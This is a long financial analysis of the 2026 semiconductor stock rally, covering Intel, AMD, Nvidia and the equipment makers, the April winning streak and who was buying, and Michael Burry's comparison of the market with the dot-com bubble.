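In the weeks before its results, Intel announced several deals that probably helped the shares. It agreed to keep supplying Google with CPUs and to co-design other data-centre chips. It also joined Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project with Elon Musk's SpaceX, xAI and Tesla. Even so, the shares had already made about half of their rise for the year, on a logarithmic scale, by 17 April, when Intel was still forecasting no profit.

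The results were much better than that forecast, but about 6 of the 29 cents of adjusted profit per share came from a one-time gain, and Intel had also sold stock it had previously written down. Without the gain, profit per share would have been 77 percent higher than a year earlier, when it was only 13 cents. Tan and Zinsner said AI-driven businesses made up 60 percent of revenue and had grown 40 percent. Total revenue grew only 7 percent, so revenue from the rest of the company must have fallen by about a fifth, partly because Intel had sold a majority stake in its Altera chip unit.

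Under standard accounting rules, Intel lost $3.7 billion. It recorded $4.1 billion of restructuring and similar charges, most of which appear to be a write-down of businesses it had bought, since the goodwill on its balance sheet fell by $3.4 billion. The rally caused a further $1.1 billion loss, because Intel holds some of its own shares in escrow for the US Department of Commerce and has to record a loss on them when the share price rises.

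The government received those shares, a 10 percent stake, in a 2025 deal in exchange for funding under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. CNBC credits the government's investment with starting Intel's revival. The investment strengthened Intel's finances and gave the government a reason to want the company to find customers. But investors had known about the stake for months when 2026 began, so it can't explain the timing of the rise.

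Intel's factory business was still losing money, with a loss of $2.4 billion in the first quarter. Only $174 million of its $5.4 billion in revenue came from outside customers. Intel expected the first customers to commit to its next manufacturing process, 14A, between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. In the risk section of its results, the company warned that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not find enough demand.

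Intel needed a customer like Apple. SiliconANGLE's *Intel shares jump on reported chip production deal with Apple* (2026) noted that the news was not a complete surprise, because Bloomberg had reported in September 2025 that Intel had approached Apple about an investment. On 5 May, Bloomberg named Samsung as another candidate to make Apple's main processors. Three days later, according to Reuters (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple and Intel had reached a preliminary deal after more than a year of talks. Neither company would comment.

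The two Apple reports lifted Intel by 29 percent, about a fifth of its gain for the year when measured logarithmically. The second added about $77 billion to Intel's value in a day. At 25 times annual profit, a normal multiple for a large chip company that spring, the deal would have to add about $3 billion to Intel's annual profit to be worth that much. Intel Foundry's sales to all outside customers were then running at $0.7 billion a year. A contract with Apple might also persuade other companies to use Intel's factories, and investors may have valued that more than Apple's own orders. The shares rose another 11 percent after President Trump announced the deal on 18 June, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026).

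Higher multiples probably account for most of the rise in Intel's shares. The company forecast zero profit in January, so its multiple of that forecast is undefined, but its revenue forecasts can be compared. Intel's forecast for the next quarter's revenue rose 17 percent between January and April, from a midpoint of $12.2 billion to $14.3 billion. That accounts for about 13 percent of the rise in the shares. Better margins account for some of the rest, but hardly most of it. On 8 May the shares traded at 82 times analysts' forecast of annual profit, and the average analyst thought they were worth about $82, a third less than their price of $125. Analysts often lag behind a fast-rising stock, as they did with Micron, but few of them yet had a forecast that would support Intel's price.

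### AMD's accelerators

AMD reported better results on 5 May. Its shares reached a record the next day, according to Cyprus Mail's *AMD shares hit all time high as AI infrastructure demand surges* (2026), and gained about 25 percent over the week. Goldman Sachs and Bernstein upgraded the stock to buy.

The reasons for AMD's 11.4 percent jump on 8 May were much weaker. OpenAI was reportedly asking Broadcom to finance the first $18 billion phase of a custom chip, and Broadcom would agree only if Microsoft committed to buying 40 percent of the chips. In *AMD, Micron shares surge on a big day for chip-sector outperformance*, Pedone reported that the analyst Gil Luria thought a dispute over this could bring OpenAI closer to AMD. That benefit is very indirect, yet AMD gained $76 billion in value that day. Another analyst, Cody Acree, mentioned a "postearnings glow" and a general return of optimism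 about data centres.

Most of AMD's extra value over the year came from profits that investors expected in 2027 or later. Its implied forecast of $1.59 a share for the second quarter was only 4 percent above the $1.53 it had earned in the last quarter of 2025, while its share price had more than doubled. By that comparison, profit growth accounts for about a twentieth of the rise. This understates AMD's prospects, because its largest orders had not yet turned into sales. Meta planned to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2026, and AMD also had an agreement with OpenAI. AMD expected "tens of billions of dollars" of annual revenue from data-centre AI in 2027.

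On 8 May AMD's shares traded at 35 times forecast annual profit, which implies a forecast of about $12.90 a share. That is twice what the company would earn in a year at its second-quarter rate. For the multiple to have stayed constant since December, analysts would have had to double their forecast in four months. They probably raised it substantially after AMD's results, but a higher multiple still seems to explain most of the share price gain. AMD's accelerator sales had fallen from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand* (2026), so the growth that investors were paying for had yet to start.

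### Why Nvidia lagged

Nvidia was the main supplier of AI accelerators, and analysts expected its revenue to grow 70 percent in its current financial year. Its shares had still gained only 15 percent by 8 May. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho, said the shift of money to AMD, Intel and Micron could be a "changing of the guard in AI".

The table below compares each company's sales growth in its latest quarter with the rise in its share price over the year to 8 May, using figures from *Semiconductor Fundamental Research Report*.

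| Company | Sales growth | Rise in share price | Part of the rise that sales account for | Price ÷ forecast profit, 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 73% | 75% | 98% | 19 |
| Broadcom | 30% | 94% | 39% | 24 |
| AMD | 38% | 321% | 22% | 35 |
| Lam Research | 24% | 258% | 17% | 37 |
| KLA | 12% | 146% | 12% | 38 |
| Intel | 7% | 463% | 4% | 82 |
| Applied Materials | −2% | 159% | none | 30 |

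Sales don't reflect changes in profit margins. Using adjusted profit per share instead raises the proportion for AMD to only 25 percent. Intel's rises to 46 percent, or 33 percent without the one-time gain, because its profit started close to zero.

Nvidia's shares had risen about as fast as its sales. If profit grows 70 percent a year, the forecast for the next 12 months rises by about 20 percent in a little over four months, because the 12-month window moves forward. Nvidia's shares rose less than that in the first months of 2026, so their price relative to forecast profit probably fell.

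Competition from Alphabet's and Amazon's own AI processors could have held Nvidia's multiple down. But Broadcom, which helps large customers design such chips, rose only 24 percent, so investors weren't simply moving from Nvidia to its competitors. Broadcom's sales were growing 30 percent a year, which would add about 10 percent over the same period. This suggests that profits and a higher multiple both contributed to its gain. Broadcom's orders also carried risks, as there were doubts about who would pay for OpenAI's chips.

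Nvidia and Broadcom also had less to gain from a shortage because their gross margins were already 71 and 77 percent. By the same arithmetic used for Micron, a 10 percent price increase would raise Nvidia's gross profit by 14 percent and Intel's by 24 percent. Investors looking for the next company to benefit from scarce supply had reason to choose one whose margins were still low.

Size probably mattered too. Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion on 8 May. Its 15 percent gain had added about $680 billion in value, more than AMD or Micron added and about 50 percent more than Intel added with its 238 percent gain.

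### The equipment makers

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research sell machines to chip factories. Applied Materials and Lam mainly make machines that add thin layers of material to a wafer or etch patterns into them, and KLA makes machines that detect defects. Axios reported that all three stocks more than doubled in the second quarter. If Applied Materials and KLA rose a little less than Lam up to 8 May, the three together contributed about 7 percentage points of the index's 66% gain.

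Shares of chip-equipment makers rose because investors expected chipmakers short of capacity to buy more machines. Micron was spending more than it had planned in December. Intel had expected its 2026 capital expenditure to be flat or lower, but in April it forecast flat spending, with most of the money going to equipment that directly increases output. Lam's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, and its profit of $1.27 a share beat analysts' forecast of $1.17.

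That growth is far too small to explain a 73 percent rise in the shares in four months, and Applied Materials' latest quarterly sales were lower than a year before. Most of the rise in all three stocks therefore came from higher multiples. Investors had a reasonable argument for paying more. Memory makers could install much of the new equipment only when their new buildings were ready, so the equipment makers' profits would arrive much later than Micron's.

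Shares of equipment makers such as Lam were partly an indirect bet on memory. Attributing their entire gain to the memory boom would raise memory's share of the index's rise from a seventh to about a quarter, but that is too high because Intel, TSMC and others buy the same machines. In the long run, betting on equipment makers also conflicts with betting on memory makers, because the new factories that would bring Lam orders would end the shortage that kept Micron's chip prices high.

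## The April winning streak and the buyers behind it

The chip index rose on all 18 trading days from 31 March to 24 April, gaining 47 percent in total. This streak accounted for about three quarters of the index's gain between its March low and 8 May. The iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX), a fund that trades like a stock and holds 30 US-listed chip companies, rose on the same days. It follows a different index from the Philadelphia one, with similar limits on the weight of the largest members. Sumit (2026), in *Semiconductor ETFs Have Never Had a Run Like This*, reported that SOXX's previous longest streak was 15 days in 2014, when it gained only about 8 percent.

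The length of the streak was partly luck, so the size of the gain needs more explanation than the number of days. SMH, a rival fund with far more of its money in Nvidia, gained 33 percent between 30 March and 23 April, but its streak ended after 13 days when it slipped 0.04 percent on 20 April.

### The news on the biggest days

SOXX or the chip index gained at least 2 percent on ten of the 18 days. The SOXX gains below come from the closing prices in Stoculator's *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX) NASDAQ* up to 22 April and from Sumit's figure for 23 April. The last row shows the chip index.

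| Day | Gain | Main news |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 6.1% | The United States and Iran both signalled that they might end the war |
| 1 April | 3.0% | No clear cause, though Micron rose by more than 10% |
| 8 April | 6.5% | A two-week ceasefire; oil fell 16.4% |
| 9 April | 2.2% | Progress in peace talks |
| 10 April | 2.1% | Strong first-quarter revenue at TSMC |
| 14 April | 2.0% | None identified |
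| 17 April | 2.4% | None identified |
| 22 April | 2.6% | A longer ceasefire; new AI chips from Alphabet |
| 23 April | 2.1% | A strong sales forecast from Texas Instruments |
| 24 April | 4.3% | Intel's results |

The two big days of war news accounted for about 31 percent of the streak's gain, measured logarithmically. On 31 March investors were reacting to press reports rather than an agreement. The Wall Street Journal had reported that President Trump was willing to stop the fighting even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Much of that day's jump reversed a 4.2 percent fall the day before, so SOXX ended only 1.6 percent above its 27 March close. The ceasefire brokered by Pakistan was firmer news, and *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends sharply higher on US-Iran ceasefire* (Culp and Agarwal, 2026) described a broad relief rally.

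Company news on 10, 23 and 24 April accounts for another 21 percent. Intel's shares rose 23.6 percent on the 24th, which, given the company's weight, added only a little over one percentage point to the index. Most of the index's 4.3 percent gain that day came from other companies, including Nvidia, whose investors probably took Intel's results as evidence of broad demand for AI chips.

The explanations for the rises on 1, 9 and 22 April, which made up about 20 percent of the gain, are weaker. Micron's jump on 1 April may have been a delayed response to TrendForce's forecast the day before that memory prices would rise steeply again. On 22 April oil rose 3.9 percent even though the ceasefire had been extended, so the extension did not much reassure oil traders, at least.

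The other 28 percent of the gain came on ten days when the rise had no obvious cause. Some of it may be a slow response to company news, since TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, both raised their 2026 forecasts during the streak. But Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for 24 April listed "AI enthusiasm, momentum, performance chasing, and fundamental earnings strength" as the forces behind chip stocks, and the second and third have nothing to do with company news.

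### Recovering from the war slump

Part of the streak reversed the losses of March. SOXX closed at a record $368.00 on 25 February and at $352.29 on the 27th, the last trading day before the war. By 30 March it had fallen to $309.79. On 8 April, the sixth day of the streak, it closed at $370.40, above its February record.

The chip index gained 19 percent in those six days, which is about 45 percent of the streak's gain on a logarithmic scale, or 35 percent of the whole rise from the low to 8 May. Investors only had to stop worrying about the war to pay what they had paid in February, and did not need a new opinion about chips. The estimate slightly overstates the effect of this relief, because SOXX had already lost 4 percent in the two days before the fighting began.

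The ceasefire is a poor explanation for the other 12 days, because American crude cost almost exactly the same on 24 April as on 8 April. The S&P 500 gained 5.6 percent between those dates, and the chip index 23.5 percent.

### How stretched the rally was

Benzinga's *Michael Burry Just Did Another 'Big Short'* (2026) reported three measures for SOXX at the end of the streak that chart analysts use to judge whether a price has risen too far, too fast. The fund was 43 percent above its 200-day moving average, its 14-day relative strength index was near 85, and it was up 37 percent for the month even after a 2 percent fall on 27 April. The monthly gain put it on course for its best month since its launch in 2001.

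The 200-day average is the mean of the last 200 closing prices, which cover almost ten months. A long, steady rise can lift a price far above this average, as can a sudden surge. SOXX had gained 150 percent in 12 months, and a fund that did so at a perfectly even pace would finish the year 41 percent above its 200-day average. SOXX's gap of 43 percent therefore mostly reflects the year's gains and shows little about April.

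The relative strength index (RSI) compares the size of recent gains and losses on a scale from 0 to 100:

RSI = 100 − 100 ÷ (1 + average daily gain ÷ average daily loss)

SOXX's relative strength index (RSI) stood at 85 on 24 April, its highest reading since January 2011. Chart analysts usually treat a reading above 70 as "overbought". At 85, the average gain is 5.7 times the average loss. SOXX had gone 18 days without a loss, so a calculation using only the last 14 days would have given 100. The usual method gives older days gradually less weight instead, and about a quarter of the average loss from late March still counted on 24 April.

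### What followed earlier readings like these

| Signal | Earlier cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip index rises at least nine days in a row | 8 | Higher in seven of eight cases after one, three and six months; median gain of 15.6% after 12 months |
| SMH's RSI goes above 80 (since 2015) | 3 | Lower after six and 12 months every time |
| The chip index is more than 16% above its 50-day average | not published | Weaker short-term returns |

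The figures on streaks come from Index.vn. The average gain 12 months after a streak was 28 percent, but gains of 120 percent after a streak in 1994 and 56 percent after one in 2016 raised that average. The other six cases averaged about 8 percent. SOXX returned 32 percent a year over the decade to April 2026, so even a 28 percent gain is not unusual for chip stocks. None of the earlier streaks resembled this one, since long streaks had typically brought gains of 8 to 10 percent.

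AllMind published the figures for SMH. In the worst of the three cases, the fund lost a third of its value in the year after the 2021 signal. It lost more than 12 percent in the six months after the June 2024 signal. Three cases are far too few to establish a rule, and technology stocks in general were falling during the loss that followed the 2021 signal.

Jonathan Krinsky, who analyses charts at the brokerage BTIG, gave the warning about the 50-day average. The Miami Herald's *Micron sits at the center of a red-hot chip rally* (2026) reported his view on 20 April without giving the number of cases or the size of the returns. SOXX then rose about another 10 percent in four days.

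When the streak ended, the chip index fell 1.0 percent on 27 April and 3.4 percent the next day. Nathan Peterson of the broker Charles Schwab advised clients to slow down, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Schwab Analyst* (2026). He was worried about "overhead supply", meaning shares whose owners bought near the top and will sell once they break even. The index was 12 percent above its 24 April peak by 8 May and about 31 percent above it on 29 June, but in early December it was lower. The signals were useless for timing a sale but had some value as a warning about the following six months or more.

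### How buying can feed itself

Burry called the rise "technical", meaning that it had more to do with the mechanics of trading than with the companies' business. Rising prices can force or tempt people to buy more in several ways.

Trend-following funds use computer models to buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. A typical model compares today's price with past averages. When a market recovers from a slump and rises above one of those averages, the fund switches from selling to buying, and its purchases can push the price above the next one.

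These funds bought heavily in April. Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026), a broker's copy of a Goldman Sachs note, put their purchases of American stocks at $19 billion in the week before 13 April. Goldman expected them to buy another $43.5 billion over the following week if prices stayed flat, and $29.9 billion even if prices fell. It estimated the S&P 500's short- and medium-term trigger levels at 6,725 and 6,739. The index had risen past both in one day on news of the ceasefire, from about 6,617 to 6,783, so the news probably set off a good deal of automatic buying.

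But Goldman's figures are model estimates for all American stocks, and trend followers mostly trade futures on whole indexes. Their purchases can help explain why the S&P 500 rose 5.6 percent after the ceasefire, but not why chip stocks rose four times as much.

Leveraged funds have to buy after every rise. Suppose a fund promises three times the daily return of chip stocks and has $10 billion of investors' money. It needs $30 billion of exposure, which it usually gets through contracts with banks that hold the shares. If chip stocks rise 5 percent, the fund gains $1.5 billion, so it now has $11.5 billion and needs exposure of $34.5 billion. Its existing exposure has grown to only $31.5 billion, so it must add $3 billion before the next day. In general,

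extra exposure = L × (L − 1) × the fund's assets × the day's rise

where L is the multiple the fund promises. For a triple fund, the first part comes to 6. A fund that promises three times the opposite of the market's return has L = −3, which gives 12, so it has to buy back twice as much per dollar of assets. Both kinds of fund sell after a fall, which makes bad days worse.

The largest triple-leveraged chip fund, SOXL, returned 164.3 percent in April, yet its investors withdrew $9.6 billion that month, according to Morningstar's *The Semiconductor Rally Lifted April ETF Flows to $167 Billion* (2026). Each dollar withdrawn makes the fund cut three dollars of exposure, or about $29 billion in all. Assuming the withdrawals were spread evenly over the month, SOXL was a net buyer only if it began April with more than about $13 billion of assets. Its investors' profit-taking may well have cancelled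 out its automatic purchases. Another $2.3 billion went into SOXS, a fund that gains three times as much as chip stocks fall, which added to the selling when the money arrived.

Call options can have a similar effect. A call gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and the dealer who sells it loses money if the shares rise. To protect themselves, dealers buy some shares. They may at first need 30 shares for a call on 100, then 50 if the price rises and the owner becomes more likely to use the option. With 100,000 such calls outstanding, dealers would have to buy another 2 million shares. If customers have mainly sold calls to dealers, the dealers instead sell shares as the price rises.

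The accounts of the streak from Goldman, Morningstar and Benzinga contain no figures for options volume or dealers' positions in chip stocks, so the size of this effect is unknown. By 22 May, a month after the streak, Goldman's traders saw bullish behaviour among retail investors in options prices and leveraged-fund flows, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026). In April, money had been leaving the leveraged funds.

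Short sellers can also be forced to buy. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price rises, their losses grow, and some buy the shares back to avoid losing more. Their purchases raise the price further and put pressure on the remaining short sellers, which traders call a short squeeze. Wallstreetcn's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Surges Again, Records 18 Consecutive Days of Gains* (2026) summarises an argument from the financial blog ZeroHedge that squeezes and forced buying were driving chip stocks.

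Hedge funds closed short positions in early April, but mostly in funds that track the broad market. Goldman reported that short positions in US-listed ETFs fell 11.5 percent in the week to 9 April, the largest weekly drop in a decade. In the same week, hedge funds made their largest net sales of technology stock in over five years, measured in dollars, mainly by opening new short positions. Software made up about 60 percent of those net sales, and Goldman recorded net selling in nearly every other part of the sector.

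### Hedge funds sold and other investors bought

The last week of the streak looks even less like a squeeze. Hedge funds cut their technology positions by more than in any week since July 2024, and sold $1.90 of shares they owned for every dollar they spent closing short positions, according to Msika in *Goldman says hedge funds use US stock rally to cut risk*. In the month to 22 May, hedge funds sold chip and chip-equipment stocks more than any other part of the American market. "Hedge funds have not been chasing," said Vincent Lin in Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026).

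The Tribune (2026) reported that at the start of the second quarter, chip stocks made up a record 10 percent of the hedge-fund holdings that Goldman tracks. A fund that wanted only to keep that proportion had to sell as prices rose. Goldman's weekly figures cover only its own clients, but they are the most direct evidence available on who was trading chip stocks.

Lin identified the buyers as retail investors and asset managers whose clients compare them with an index. A manager who owns less of the chip stocks than the index does falls behind it when those stocks soar, and may buy more simply to avoid falling further behind.

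Fund flows support his account. From April 1 to 21, SOXX took in $2.05 billion and SMH $3.4 billion, both monthly records, according to Benzinga's *Something Historic Is Happening In Chip ETFs* (2026). Technology ETFs as a whole took in a record $14.2 billion in April, according to Morningstar. A new fund that holds only memory companies attracted $2.4 billion, nearly all its assets.

These sums are tiny beside the roughly $3 trillion that the largest chipmakers gained in value, but they could still have mattered. A price rise revalues every share, including the great majority that nobody trades, and a small amount of buying can raise the price a lot if few holders want to sell. But the flows also followed the news and the price rise, so it's impossible to tell from them how much of the rally would have happened anyway.

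There is much less evidence about forced buying in South Korea, although its stock market rose even more. The Kospi, the country's main index, was up more than 80 percent for the year when it passed 8,000 on 15 May, then fell about 12 percent from its peak within days. Goldman's clients were buying Asian stocks in May, but Goldman lists the leading markets as China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It gives no Korean figures for leveraged funds, options or short selling, so it is unclear how much forced buying contributed to the rally in Seoul.

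### Profit forecasts rose too

The main objection to a purely technical explanation is that analysts were raising their profit forecasts during the same weeks. On the 17th day of the streak, Opening Bell Daily reported that forecasts for SOXX's largest holdings had risen over the previous month, but that share prices had risen faster.

Micron shows how misleading the April gains can be on their own. Its shares closed at $461.73 on 18 March, just before it forecast record profits, and then fell below $335 by the end of the month. They rose almost 50 percent during the streak, with no new results from the company. But at $496.72 on 24 April, they were only 8 percent higher than before the March forecast. Buyers in April were largely responding to earlier good news that the war had overshadowed.

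This argument is weaker for the rest of the industry. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide chip revenue would grow 64 percent in 2026 to $1.32 trillion, with memory revenue tripling to $633 billion, the Miami Herald reported. Those figures imply that revenue from all other chips would grow only about 16 percent. Yet Intel gained 114 percent in April and AMD 74 percent, against 53 percent for Micron, according to Morningstar.

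In April, analysts expected profits in the chip industry as a whole to grow 35 percent in 2027, and by the end of June they expected 49 percent, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Advisor Perspectives. If their 2026 forecasts had stayed the same, this change would have raised expected 2027 profits by about 10 percent. The index gained 23.5 percent between 8 and 24 April, after it had already recovered from the war. Even if investors had foreseen the whole 10 percent, it would account for less than half of that gain. Analysts probably raised their 2026 forecasts too, so higher expected profits likely explain a larger share, but a rise in the earnings multiple must still have supplied a good part of the gain in the streak's last 12 days.

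## Burry's comparison with 1999–2000

Burry had already bet against chip stocks when he warned on 8 May that the market resembled the last months of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet and technology shares that peaked in March 2000. *Michael Burry Says SOX 'Will Return To Earth'* (Suresh, 2026) reported the bet on 27 April, just after the chip index's 18-day winning streak. The Miami Herald presented the bet as financial backing for the warning, which could suggest that the warning came first.

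Burry used put options on SOXX that expire in January 2027. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date, so it gains value when the market falls. His strike was $330. In the same post, he wrote that the chip index would "return to earth".

SOXX closed at about $460 on 24 April, judging by its gain for the month, so the strike was roughly 28 percent below the market price. If the fund then kept pace with the chip index, it was near $515 on 8 May, and the strike was 36 percent below that. SOXX had last traded at about $330 on 31 March, the first day of the rebound, so the puts would have value at expiry only if the fund had lost all its gains since that day. A fall of a third from the 8 May price would leave them worthless at that point, although Burry could sell them earlier at a profit if chip stocks dropped quickly.

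The bet did not need a repeat of 2000. Even at $330, SOXX would have cost almost 80 percent more than in April 2025.

The bet was also a modest part of his portfolio. On 4 May, his puts on SOXX, the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index, Nvidia, Oracle and the software company Palantir made up 6.9 percent of it, according to *Michael Burry Makes Strong Bet On Big Tech, Semis Falling In 2027* (Malik, 2026). Burry called that a little above his normal maximum. A put buyer can lose only what he paid, so if Burry was wrong about every put, he would lose about 7 percent of his portfolio. He had another 2.5 percent in direct short sales of Palantir and Tesla. *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts* (Jain, 2026) reported that he bought more SOXX puts at the same strike on 6 May.

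Meanwhile, Burry was buying software stocks. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Bets Against Red-Hot Chip Stocks* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Salesforce and several others that he had bought over the previous two months, after fears about AI and the war had pushed their prices down.

Burry argues in his posts, roughly, that stock prices no longer respond to economic news. He says they rise because they have been rising, and that nearly all the enthusiasm is about AI. In his view, the chip index is following the path it took before March 2000, so the rally is likely to end the same way.

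### Economic news on the day of the warning

On 8 May the S&P 500 closed at a record high even though the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index had fallen to its lowest level ever. Burry took this as evidence that investors had stopped paying attention to the economy.

But that day also brought news that American employers had added 115,000 jobs in April, about twice the 55,000 that economists expected, according to TIKR's *Michael Burry Warns of Dot-Com Bubble Repeat* (2026). Wage growth was weaker than forecast, and the number of technology jobs kept falling. fnnews (2026) suggested that investors gave the jobs figures more weight than the day's bad news because they hoped that oil prices, which were depressing consumers, would fall after the war.

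Investors also reacted to economic news in the following days. Chip stocks led the market down on 12 May after data showed that inflation had surged in April, index.vn reported. Higher inflation tends to mean higher interest rates, which reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away. The two largest daily gains of the April streak had also followed news, in that case about the war.

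In *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026*, Burry noted that the market had barely moved when the United States announced the end of its offensive operations against Iran. Investors may have expected the announcement, but Burry found that surprising because recent news had pointed to a ground invasion.

His claim holds up better for chip stocks than for the market as a whole. The jobs report and consumer sentiment can't explain Micron's 15.5 percent rise in one day. That is unsurprising, because Micron's largest customers are cloud companies whose budgets don't depend much on how households feel that month.

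Consumer sentiment is also one of the clearest differences from the dot-com bubble. The Michigan index reached its record high in January 2000, two months before the market peaked, but in May 2026 it was at its lowest level since the survey began.

### Rising prices and a single theme

Trading data from April partly support the claim that stocks were "going straight up because they have been going straight up". Trend-following funds and asset managers lagging their benchmarks bought into the rise that month. But analysts were raising their profit forecasts at the same time, so the claim is at most half of the explanation. Burry did not entirely dismiss the other half, and in his April post he called the story of shortages during a huge expansion of data centres "a powerful one".

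Burry based his remark about AI on an afternoon of listening to the car radio, where, he wrote, "no one is discussing anything else". This can't be literally true, since American and Iranian forces exchanged fire that day, but share prices support the general point. Only about 46 percent of stocks rose on 8 May, according to TheStreet Pro, and a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts was still below its high from the end of February. Morningstar's *Triple-Digit Club* (2026) counted 42 large and medium-sized American stocks that had more than doubled in the year to 8 June, more than twice the ten-year average. It attributed the vast majority of the gains to AI infrastructure and described all but a few of the stocks as overvalued.

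A single theme makes stock prices more likely to fall together, though not necessarily wrong, because so many of the companies depend on the same few customers. If Microsoft and Alphabet cut their budgets, Micron, Nvidia, Lam and the makers of cooling equipment would all soon lose orders. An investor who owned all of them would have much less protection than the number of stocks suggests.

Burry explained in his *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026* that he starts to bet against a market when enthusiasm for one theme has driven good companies outside it to low prices. He buys those companies and shorts the theme. His software purchases fit this approach, so his overall position could do well even if chip stocks only stopped rising while software recovered.

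### The chart

Burry published two versions of his chart comparison. On 6 May he laid the chip index since 2022 over the same index from 1996 to 2000, and wrote that the pattern was "closer than numbers alone would suggest". On 2 June he compared two-month gains, which Suresh (2026), in *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu?*, reported:

| Two months to | Chip index | Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | +99% | +37.3% |
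| 2 June 2026 | +92% | +33.4% |

These figures are very close, but the 92 percent gain almost certainly covers slightly more than two months. The chip index stood at roughly 7,900 on 2 April and closed May at 12,829. A 92 percent gain from the 2 April level would have taken it to about 15,200, which would have required an 18 percent rise in the two trading days after the end of May. A 92 percent gain from the 30 March low gives about 13,700, which is plausible and also fits Suresh's remark that SOXX had nearly doubled since the start of the year.

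A gain measured from the low can be fairly compared with the rise in 2000 only if Burry also measured that rise from a low. Suresh gives no starting date for either figure.

The resemblance was weaker on 8 May, the day of the warning. The chip index had gained about 50 percent in roughly two months, half as much as before the March 2000 peak, and the size of the gain did not match until June. But Burry's description of the speed was already right. The index had risen an average of 1.8 percent per trading day since its low on 30 March, compared with a little over 1.6 percent in the two months to 10 March 2000.

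The four-year chart is less informative than it looks. If two indexes each rise fivefold and someone scales them to fit the same frame, their lines must start and finish together, and only the path between can differ. The person drawing the chart also chooses where the newer line starts and which point on the older line matches the present. The forecast depends entirely on that second choice, which determines whether the peak is a month away or a year.

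Burry later moved the date. By November he was comparing the market's October high with March 2000, according to *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026). This is consistent with his having called May "the last months" if that phrase can cover five months, but an analogy is hard to prove wrong when its dates can be moved.

A more basic weakness is that the chart compares 2026 with only one earlier rise, which people remember because it ended in a crash. To judge how strongly the resemblance suggests another crash, an investor needs to know how often equally steep rises did not end in one.

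### Burry's record

TheStreet Pro's *The End Is Nigh?* recounts critics' joke that Burry has predicted 50 of the past two bear markets. He replied to his critics two days after the warning in *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026*, under the subtitle "About That Boy Who Cried Wolf". He pointed out that a wolf did come after the villagers in the fable stopped listening.

Burry listed the calls he thinks he got right: the crashes that began in 2000 and 2007, the 2020 crash, the collapse of meme stocks that he predicted in mid-2021, and the 2023 run on bank stocks. He conceded that the pandemic had helped the 2020 call, which he made in 2019. It helped a great deal, since nobody could have known in 2019 what would set off that crash.

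He also wrote that every other time he had supposedly called a crash, he "had said nothing at all", and that reporters had misread his regulatory filings. His explanation has some merit. Large American investment managers have to publish their holdings every quarter, and the form lists options at the value of the shares they cover. A put on $1 billion of shares may cost $30 million but appears in the filing as $1 billion, which leads to headlines about a billion-dollar bet.

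The list is incomplete, though. On 31 January 2023 Burry posted one word on Twitter, "Sell." The market rose, and two months later he wrote that he had been wrong to say it. The Miami Herald adds his 2021 warning about Tesla. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called him a "broken clock", and the shares later fell sharply. The newspaper concludes that he tends to diagnose problems correctly but too early.

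Burry's warnings about AI also began well before May. In November 2025 he compared Nvidia with Cisco (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). Cisco makes the equipment that routes internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Internet traffic kept growing for decades, much as Cisco's investors had expected, but the shares lost more than 80 percent of their value in the crash and did not close above their old high until December 2025.

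An investor who sold all chip stocks at the end of 2025 because of Burry's comparison would have missed their 66 percent gain through 8 May. An investor who sold only Nvidia, the company Burry had named, would have missed a 15 percent gain.

Burry's advice to readers was much more cautious than his own trades. According to Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026), he advised them to hold fewer technology stocks and sell nearly all of any stock whose price was rising sharply, but told most of them not to bet on a fall. In June he wrote that short sellers who sensibly cut their losses can still suffer "death by a thousand cuts", because markets usually rise. By then he had sold his Nasdaq-100 puts at a loss and replaced them with puts at a higher strike.

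### Paul Tudor Jones expected another year or two

Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager who made his name by profiting from the 1987 crash, also compared the market to 1999. He told CNBC in the week of Burry's warning that it felt like the point about a year before technology shares peaked, and that the rise could last another year or two.

Jones had already likened the market to 1999 in October 2025, calling it "so much more potentially explosive" (Fortune, 2025). If the peak was a year or more away in October and still about a year away in May, his analogy has the same defect as Burry's.

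The disagreement about timing had large financial stakes, as computer hardware stocks showed in the earlier bubble. From the end of March 1999, about a year before the market's peak, American computer hardware stocks gained 103 percent in 12 months. By the end of March 2001, they were 32 percent below their March 1999 level. An investor who sold in March 1999 missed the doubling but still did better than one who held for both years.

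If Jones was right about the timing, Burry's SOXX puts would expire worthless in January 2027, and he would not recover what he paid for them even if chip stocks crashed in 2028. Investors who followed his advice to hold fewer chip stocks faced no expiry date.

### Higher profits than in 2000

The usual objection to the comparison is that the companies in the 2026 rally were making enormous profits. Nvidia cost 19 times its forecast annual profit on 8 May, while Cisco had cost well over 100 times its annual profit at its peak. The chip index cost about 27 times forecast profit at the start of June. An investor who pays 27 times profit can do reasonably well if profits keep growing for a few years, but even very fast growth may not be enough for one who pays more than 100 times, as Cisco's shareholders found.

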